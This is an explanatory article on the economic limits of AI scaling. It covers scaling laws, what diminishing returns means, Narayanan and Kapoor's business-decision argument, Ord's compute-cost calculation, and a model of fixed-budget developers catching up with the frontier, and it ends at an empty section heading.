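# Economic limits to AI scaling: diminishing returns and whether capability trends can continue

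## What scaling is and three meanings of diminishing returns

Scaling means improving an AI model by using more computation, usually to train a larger model on more data. It has driven much of the progress in language models since 2020. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that since 2020 the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or some 10,000-fold in total, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Critics argue that spending on this scale meets diminishing returns, so capability will stop growing when further improvement is no longer worth the cost. "Diminishing returns" can mean at least three things in that argument, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

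### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set most of these in the first stage of training, known as pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

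Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter requires about two operations per token to produce the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

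Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over the tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. The loss would be zero only if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one.

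Pretraining alone yields a model that continues text. Developers then refine it, increasingly with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute, which has become more important because newer models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages. Pretraining loss does not measure those improvements, which limits what we can conclude from any law about pretraining loss.

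### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the resources that went in. For training compute its usual form is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here L(C) is the pretraining loss that a developer can reach with training compute C, provided the compute is well divided between model size and data. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training lets a model predict with certainty which name a novelist will pick for a new character. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size and depends on the units and on how the text is cut into tokens, while the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used this "power law plus constant" for models of images, video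 and mathematics problems, and divided the loss into the same two parts.

Earlier the same year, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements for language in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.050. They fitted the curve without a floor (L₀ = 0) because they saw no sign that their models were approaching one, but they noted that the trend must eventually level off because language is partly unpredictable. Their results also implied that most of any new compute should go into larger models, with data growing much more slowly.

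Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that last piece of advice. From more than 400 training runs they concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

To test it they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about the same as that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. That looks like very little, yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. (The two models also differed in small ways, such as the training algorithm, so the split between model size and data may not explain all of the gain.)

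Suppose now that b = 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.891, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Fall since previous row | Fall per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |

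At this rate, halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute.

The exponent of 0.05 in the example comes from the fit without a floor, which treats the whole loss as reducible. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the gap between the 2020 and 2022 loss exponents to small models, a way of counting parameters that left some out, and the missing floor. With a floor in the formula, the exponent on the reducible part is between 0.155 and 0.178. Ten times the compute then removes 30 to 34% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes between 50 and 90 times the compute. That is far less than a million times, but it applies to a smaller quantity, since by the 2022 formula only about 0.25 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 was reducible.

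No one knows exactly where the floor lies either, since the figure of 1.69 is an extrapolation. Pearce and Song also report a floor of 1.82 from a later re-analysis of the same data. The advice to increase model size and data together has held up better, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other groups that arrived at roughly the same proportion.

### Flattening, shortfall and unprofitability

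In the simplest sense, diminishing returns means that the curve flattens as the law predicts. One extra operation lowers the loss by a·b·C^(−b−1), which shrinks as C grows for any positive a and b, whatever the height of the floor. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper did much to encourage larger models, wrote that because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Defenders of further scaling argue that returns have diminished in this sense all along.

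A curve can flatten without a shortfall, which occurs when a large run ends with a higher loss than the curve fitted to smaller runs predicted. Detecting one requires a prediction made before the run ends, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a formula with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, OpenAI used this formula to predict its final loss with high accuracy. GPT-4 showed no shortfall, even though it was much further along the curve than the small runs, at a point where each operation lowers the loss far less.

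However, the 2022 formula shows one way a shortfall can happen. If the data stays fixed at Gopher's 300 billion tokens while the model grows without limit, the term for model size shrinks toward zero but the term for data stays the same. The loss therefore never drops below about 1.94, which is roughly what Chinchilla reached with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. A developer who ran out of good text but kept buying chips would see its loss drift above the curve in this way. A poor fit can also make it look as if there is a shortfall. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line of best achievable losses bends slightly, so projections from very small models disagree with those from larger ones.

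The economic meaning is unprofitability, where the next dollar of spending brings in less than a dollar. In a hypothetical case, a training run costs $100 million and the model earns $300 million after the cost of serving its users. A run ten times as large costs $1 billion and falls exactly on the loss curve, with a reducible loss 11% lower. If the better model earns $2 billion, the extra $900 million of spending brings in an extra $1.7 billion, so the larger run is worthwhile even though the curve is flattening. If it earns $1.1 billion, the project as a whole is still profitable, but the extra $900 million brings in only $800 million, and the developer should have stopped sooner. The loss curve is the same in both cases. A run could also fall short of the curve and still be very profitable if customers valued the modest improvement enough.

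Whether scaling remains worthwhile depends on how loss translates into abilities and how much people will pay for those abilities. Some evidence suggests that the translation is not one-to-one. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the generative loss had almost stopped falling. They concluded that approaching the lowest achievable loss need not mean diminishing returns in what a model learns about content. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point with a thought experiment. Appending random tokens to every training text would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove. Progress would then look much smaller as a share of the total loss, even though the model knew just as much about language.

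This is a reason to doubt that a flat curve means a poor investment, but it does not show that the investment is good. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares the observed fivefold yearly growth in training compute with what a profit-maximizing developer would choose, and finds that the observed rate is too fast under most assumptions about demand. That rate is consistent with profit only if the price buyers will pay holds up well as quality rises. Loss figures alone cannot show whether this condition holds, because it depends on customers.

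### Where an economic limit could act

Physical computation is only part of what improves a model. Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, and the factor saved is the compute efficiency gain. The description in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* covers algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Effective compute combines the two: it is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains made since some base year. Its yearly growth therefore splits into three factors:

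growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × compute efficiency gain

Epoch AI estimates that spending on training grows about 3.5-fold a year. Since training compute grows fivefold, a dollar must buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before. Direct estimates for chips are fairly close to this. Epoch AI puts the annual increase at 1.49 times since 2023, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 1.3 times.

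The efficiency gain is harder to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year, that do not all measure the same thing. The highest is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running open-weight models (which anyone can download), adjusted for cheaper hardware. It therefore reflects the efficiency of running models more than of training them.

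If better methods triple efficiency each year, they combine with rising spending and cheaper computation to increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. An economic limit would act directly on spending. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow about 4.3-fold a year. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.155, the reducible loss would then fall by about 20% a year instead of 34%. Cheaper computation and better methods also affect profitability, since a training run that would lose money this year may cost little enough to be profitable in two years.

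It is doubtful, though, that the other factors would continue. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates efficiency gains at only 2.1-fold a year and attributes 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. If that is right, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms results from larger budgets, and a halt in spending would slow efficiency gains too.

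Spending faces more than one limit. Money buys more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run has grown 1.69-fold a year and the length of the run 1.53-fold, while each chip has become 1.41 times faster a year. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have been able to grow this fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that this cannot continue once they hold most of those chips. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, and speeding that up would require raising capital expenditure (spending on data centers and chips), which is already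 approaching $1 trillion a year.

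## Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling as a business decision

In June 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made an early version of the economic argument in their newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil*. They argued that companies would stop building larger models when doing so no longer made commercial sense, and that nobody could reliably predict when that would happen. Their conclusion is about profitability, although they based it partly on the loss curve and the supply of data. Since then they have shifted their focus from how far capability will rise to how slowly society will absorb it, and readers often mistake their claims about one for claims about the other.

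### The argument of June 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor began by noting that scaling laws predict perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. Users care whether a model can translate a contract or repair a program, and no law predicts how much compute a model needs to gain such abilities. Larger models had so far brought new abilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no regularity that guaranteed more.

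They have since softened this position. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that technical capabilities are more predictable than social effects. They described as "eerily accurate" the 2021 technical forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. One good forecaster picked out in hindsight is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can sometimes extrapolate capabilities without a law to rely on.

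Narayanan and Kapoor expected a plateau because language models may be able to do only the kinds of task that appear in their training data. If so, once the data contains every kind of task it ever will, adding more does nothing. They leaned toward this view but called the evidence incomplete. No plateau had appeared by November 2026. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as previously took two. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the figure. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended an overview of the scaling debate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond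 human ability, was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check.

None of this refutes their best-known claim, that scaling *alone* had virtually no chance of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. Developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so nobody has tested scaling alone.

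Data was another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it pointless to ask when companies would run out, because a company can always get more by paying copyright holders more or accepting more public backlash. Even a huge new source may add little. YouTube held about 150 billion minutes of video. At 150 words a minute, that much nonstop speech would come to more than 22 trillion words, but much of the footage is music, still images or video games. They put the usable amount far below the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 model, and expected filtering to reduce it further, by at least a factor of ten.

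Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that models could produce their own training text in bulk. Developers used such synthetic data to fix particular weaknesses, for example in mathematics or in languages with little written material, but not to replace their main supply of text. The main exception was self-play, in which a program such as AlphaZero uses a lot of computation to find good moves in a game, trains a network to pick those moves quickly, and then searches again with the better network. This works because the rules determine who has won. They thought the method might also work for writing code, but would not work for most open-ended tasks.

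Narayanan and Kapoor drew this line in roughly the right place, but the exceptions have turned out to matter more than they implied. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. The easily verified tasks include much of programming, which is a large market.

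The most clearly economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was that a bigger model would be a poor business move even if it had new abilities, because a lack of capability was not what held customers back. Developers could have built many applications with the models of 2024 but had not, partly because of cost. An agent, a program in which a model takes many steps toward a goal, might call the model tens or hundreds of times for a single task. Prices, which Narayanan and Kapoor used as a rough guide to model size, seemed to support their view. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least about as capable, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than Claude 3 Opus and cost a fifth as much.

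A smaller model can still need a larger training run. By the 2022 formula in the previous section, a model with 10 billion parameters could match the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, if it trained on about 14 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take nearly 50% more compute, but each token the model processed in use would then take about 20 billion operations instead of 140 billion. After about 2.3 trillion tokens of use, the savings would exceed the extra training compute. A popular product can easily process enough tokens for this to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected training compute to keep rising while models shrank. They pointed to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which took 20 times as much training compute as the original Llama model of about the same size.

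Training compute did keep rising, but the prediction about size is harder to judge. *Notes and updates on GPT 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about ten times that of GPT-4, so at least one company did try a much bigger run. The same post cites Epoch AI's view that the next model, GPT-5, was not a major scale-up over GPT-4.5, which fits its lower cost and faster output. The pressure toward cheaper models still looked strong in 2025. It is unclear whether the largest models of late 2026 are again the most capable. Leading developers generally do not publish parameter counts, and price is a poor guide to size because it also reflects better hardware, better software and profit margins.

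Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nothing in a trend line shows that the trend is about to end. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose for decades and then stalled in the 2000s. Manufacturers had decided that further increases cost too much and achieved little, because the processor no longer limited a computer's overall performance. Airplane speeds leveled off in the 1970s, mainly because the market came to value fuel efficiency more than speed. Some commentators blame the United States' 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the ban cannot be holding civil aircraft back, because they cruise well below the speed of sound.

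These cases show that a trend can stop for commercial reasons even when engineers could still extend it. Progress can still continue in other ways. Processors kept improving after clock speeds stalled, partly because manufacturers put several cores on each chip. Similarly, model size could level off while training compute and efficiency kept growing.

In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scaling might continue by another factor of a hundred or so, or might already be over. At the average rate Epoch AI reports since 2020, the largest training runs would have grown about fiftyfold between then and November 2026. That average may not fit those years exactly, but scaling was evidently not over. Their forecast covered everything from no further growth to a hundredfold increase, so it was hard to get wrong and gives investors little to act on.

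### December 2024: scaling not yet dead

By the end of 2024, industry opinion had reversed. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". In December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling dead.

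Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but saw more than one possible reason. Some runs may have failed for technical reasons, such as faults in training across several data centers. Other models may have been only slightly better than GPT-4, leading companies to shelve them or spend months improving them. Only the second explanation would be evidence of a limit, and that limit might be temporary. GPT-4 and its rivals had used most of the readily available data, so going further required new ideas, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts. They argued that nobody could say model scaling was over until companies had tried many such ideas and failed. Training compute has since grown, which supports their caution but does not show how much the larger runs improved the models.

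The industry's abrupt change of mind led Narayanan and colleagues to recommend that journalists and policymakers stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. Insiders do know about unreleased models, but because several companies are close to the frontier, they estimated this advantage at a few months at most, which helps little with a three-year forecast. Universities have as much technical expertise as AI companies, and they thought the question didn't call for that expertise anyway, because the most important factor was whether scaling would make business sense. Insiders also have commercial motives. Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to call it exhausted once he ran a startup with much less capital. Their main example of insiders' bad track record was a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars.

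The point about motives is good, but the case as a whole is weaker than its tone suggests. Showing that insiders forecast worse than other people would require a systematic study of past predictions, the kind of study Narayanan and colleagues said would be interesting to do. They also mention an August 2024 Epoch AI analysis that found scaling could continue until 2030, so the optimistic view did not come only from people with something to sell. Six months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves treated insiders' statements as evidence when they took chief executives' more modest talk about AGI as a possible sign that scaling was nearly finished. That is defensible, because a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. But by November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were describing many AI chief executives as expecting a century's progress within a few years, so the more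 modest talk had not lasted.

Private information may also matter more now than it did in 2024. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, according to Patel, to estimate how much faster the company's research had become. The public has seen only part of what METR found.

With model scaling in doubt, companies were turning to inference compute. Narayanan and colleagues expected it to bring rapid short-term gains, mostly on problems with clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematics. They expected little improvement in translation, because a model cannot deduce the meaning of an unfamiliar idiom by reasoning for longer. Their own experiments with imperfect checkers had also made them doubt that endless retries would help. They expected progress to become more uneven and less predictable, and to depend more on algorithms than on hardware investment.

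Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the unevenness, and also right that the poor performance of reasoning models as agents at the time could be fixed. On CORE-Bench, their test of whether agents can reproduce the code behind research papers, an agent running OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 24%, while one running the non-reasoning model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%. They blamed unsuitable prompts and a lack of training with real tools, and thought that fixing these might let agents build complete apps from a single request. In May 2026, they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticized Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs, but acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without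 getting stuck.

The prediction about hardware has been less accurate. Frontier developers did not shift their spending from chips to ideas, as the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute shows. Narayanan and colleagues had also hoped that the end of model scaling would let startups and universities compete with large companies on fairly even terms. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, instead describes two or three labs consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. But the hope of Narayanan and colleagues depended on model scaling ending, which had not clearly happened.

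### Capability and social impact

In the same December essay, the three made a claim that does not depend on scaling. They called the link between capability gains and real-world usefulness extremely weak, because companies take years to build good products and customers take years to adopt them. An app that orders food correctly 80% of the time is impressive, but nobody would rely on it.

This became the main theme of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use them), adoption (the decision to use those products) and diffusion through the wider economy. Each stage has its own speed limit.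 A new model can reach millions of people overnight, but a hospital or law firm may need years to reorganize its work around it.

Many readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving, especially after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. That month, Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that companies had kept scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and seen diminishing returns in capability. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they predict slow timelines because "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither disappointment with one model nor a breakthrough should therefore change how sympathetic anyone is to their thesis. They saw GPT-5 mainly as a better product, one that chose automatically when to reason at length. Previously, fewer than 1%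 of ChatGPT users had used the reasoning models on any given day, nearly a year after their release.

But they also make some claims about capability. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Better models could prove these predictions wrong even if businesses were slow to adopt the models.

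Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that adoption limits the pace of innovation. Narayanan calls this a "speed limit" in the slides of his 2025 talk *AI as Normal Technology*. They reason that AI has already learned most of what the internet can teach and must now learn by doing, so developers have to wait for real use to reveal failures. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay: the time it takes to collect data from real use, and people's reluctance to be test subjects while a system still has faults. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, compares AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of playing against itself to surpass every human at chess. Waymo's cars, after some 20 years of development, still did not serve freeways or snowy roads when Newman wrote, because engineers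 had to learn from road trials.

This claim is hard to reconcile with the guide. If capability can advance only as fast as people adopt AI, then fast advances during slow adoption are evidence against the theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be indifferent to breakthroughs. The conflict mostly disappears if adoption limits progress only where AI must learn from the outside world. Developers can improve a programming agent by running tests on its code millions of times, but they cannot test a new drug or an economic policy that way. The uneven progress of 2026 fits this narrower version. It does not settle Newman's question of whether a system that becomes superhuman at programming would gain skills that carry over to other fields.

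In the second half of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor both said they did not expect capability to stall. In July, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were "advancing very rapidly" and added, "We're not AI skeptics" (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Narayanan said the framework would hold unless there was a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and still saw human and organizational change as the main bottleneck.

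The nearest they seem to have come to the question of scaling in those months is a list of things that might slow AI research. It appears in a summary of an experiment in which AI agents attempted two open-ended research projects and the original researchers rejected both results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, mention limits on compute and the need for real-world data as possible bottlenecks even if agents become good researchers. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

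1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up half of the work a hundredfold, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up nine tenths of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about nine times as fast, which is a large gain. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much of the work stays slow. In September, Narayanan suggested that some of it always will. In a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its own research is automated, he predicted that people would hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize.

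### From slow adoption to less investment

People who cite Narayanan and Kapoor in debates about scaling often extend their work to argue that if businesses adopt AI slowly, AI companies will earn too little to justify ever larger training runs, investors will hold back, and capability will grow more slowly. This is mostly an inference from their work. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to it in June 2024, when they argued that cost was holding back adoption and that bigger models therefore made little business sense. But they concluded that companies would build smaller models and train them for longer, with total training compute still rising. In their later work, they argue that slow adoption holds back innovation by depriving developers of experience, which would happen however much investors were willing to spend.

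Others make the financial argument directly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that uncertain returns on projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars will lead investors to deploy products and look at the results before committing more. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian public policy institute, likewise argues that the payoff depends on how fast organizations adopt AI, which happens "at human speed".

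The Takshashila paper also gives a reason why slow adoption might not restrain spending for some time. Each large firm fears falling behind more than it fears wasting money, so they all invest heavily at once, whatever their customers are doing. If Epoch AI is right, slow adoption should lead to smaller increases in spending early on, but in Takshashila's account the effect could come much later, as heavy losses for firms that have already built the data centers.

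## The view that each equal gain costs many times more than the last

Narayanan and Kapoor argued mostly from how customers behave and how much data exists. Other critics use the scaling laws to calculate how much compute the next improvement would take, and they find that each equal gain takes many times as much as the one before. The multiple depends about as much on the unit used to measure gains as on the scaling law itself.

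### A million times the compute

The best-known version of the calculation is in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord that the research organization Forethought released. Ord takes the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls with compute by an exponent of 0.05, and defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its loss. Accuracy, a, then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so

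C = k·a²⁰

where k is a constant. Doubling accuracy, which means halving the loss, takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. The graph in the 2020 paper shows the same thing: loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows by a factor of a million. Doubling accuracy through data would take about 2,000 times as much of it, and through model size about 8,000 times as many parameters. For comparison, a scientist who averages repeated measurements can halve the random error by taking four times as many.

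Ord finds the same pattern in the models people have used. GPT-3 was noticeably better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times the compute. Ord remarks that in most areas of life, we would expect to notice an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources.

The figure of a million depends on a fit without a floor. If the fit includes a floor, halving the loss above it takes only 50 to 90 times the compute. Ord thinks the 2022 Chinchilla results make the outlook for scaling worse, because their curve flattens faster than a power law. He is right about the total loss, since Chinchilla's was 1.94 and no amount of compute could halve it with a floor of 1.69.

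Accuracy in Ord's sense is also only one possible scale. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 doubles accuracy on his scale, but it reduces perplexity, which is in effect the number of tokens the model is choosing among, from about 400 to about 20.

Ord thinks better methods do not solve the problem. If they cut the compute needed for any given loss to a third each year, k shrinks but the exponent stays at 20, so the next doubling of accuracy still multiplies the compute by a million. This holds only if the methods help small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* ties most efficiency gains to the size of the run, which suggests that they do not. If the study is right, the exponent has fallen and Ord is too pessimistic, at least about developers who can afford large runs.

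Ord claims that progress looks impressive per year but poor per dollar. He does not conclude that scaling is a mistake, and he allows that financial returns may rise much faster than technical scores. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he said he was neutral on whether the pretraining laws would keep holding. He expected scaling to matter perhaps half as much to future progress as it had since 2020, with appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He also said new forms of scaling might take over as old ones run out, which would make the long-run trend a stack of S-shaped curves. The fast progress of 2026 therefore does little to test his view.

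### The trillion-dollar programmer

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the argument in dollars. It takes the curve that OpenAI fitted to its models' performance on programming problems, assumes that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and converts the scores into the chance that a program written by the model would work. A $10 million model would succeed 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, a $1 billion model about 80% (according to CSET's summary), and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. Increasing spending 100,000-fold, from $10 million to $1 trillion, would cut the failure rate by a factor of four, from 36% to about 9%.

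Larger models also cost more to run. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, in line with the Chinchilla results, the cost of using a model rises with the square root of its training cost. A model that costs a hundred times as much to train is then ten times as expensive to use.

The extrapolation was already out of date as a forecast of what programs would be able to do when it appeared. Lohn reported that a system using GPT-4 with some adaptations already held the record on the same programming test, at 94.4%. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on HumanEval, the test from which OpenAI had drawn its problems. Dario Amodei later put that model's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's curve covered only a subset of the problems and models may have seen public test questions in training.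 Even so, within a year, a model reached a score that would have cost about a trillion dollars on Lohn's curve, for well under a ten-thousandth of that amount.

This does not refute the curve, which shows the gains from more compute if methods stay as they were in 2023. Methods have since changed, and Lohn himself stressed that ingenuity was outperforming investment. His argument that OpenAI's release dates showed a slowdown was weaker. The gaps between successive GPT models had been about 250, 500 and 1,000 days, which would suggest 2,000 for the next. GPT-5 arrived 877 days after GPT-4, though OpenAI could choose which model to call GPT-5.

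### How a fixed budget could catch up

If money buys less and less, rich developers should find it hard to stay ahead of poor ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, build a model of this. It compares two developers who start with the same $1,000 training budget. One spends $1,000 on every later run, while the other, which stands for the frontier, multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both face the same scaling law:

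L(C) = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Both also benefit from outside progress. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The effective compute of the fixed-budget developer therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and that of the frontier developer about 14-fold. Since $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations at the start, the difference between their losses after t years is roughly

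gap = 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

The two terms are the reducible losses of the fixed-budget developer and the frontier developer. With unrounded figures they develop as follows:

| Year | Frontier budget per run | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
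| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 14 | $55 billion | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.041 |

At first the frontier developer pulls away. Then it gets so close to the floor that it has almost nothing left to gain, while its rival still removes about 19% of its own reducible loss every year. If G is the yearly growth in effective compute for the fixed budget, H the growth for the frontier and b the exponent, the gap peaks after

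t = ln(ln H / ln G) / (b·ln(H/G))

years, which here is about 3.3. With the smaller exponent of the 2020 law it would take roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the gap changes little if the frontier developer stops raising its budget after five years, since by then more money buys so little.

Running models should become affordable even faster than training them. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user with a fixed budget per token can then run a model nine times as large each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a model nine times as large takes about 81 times the compute, so the user can soon run the best model available.

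The result depends on the assumption that all models are learning to predict the same human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens when models learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, because such models can acquire skills that the text does not contain. They also note that a tiny difference in loss may decide a contest between two systems. In the evidence they had in 2025, cheap commercial models were catching up with the best, but the gap between open models of a fixed size and the frontier looked constant or growing.

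Another difficulty is that the two reducible losses in the table can be compared in two ways, which give opposite answers about whether the fixed-budget developer is catching up. The difference between the losses shrinks after year 3, but their ratio keeps growing, from about 2 in year 3 to about 16 in year 14.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

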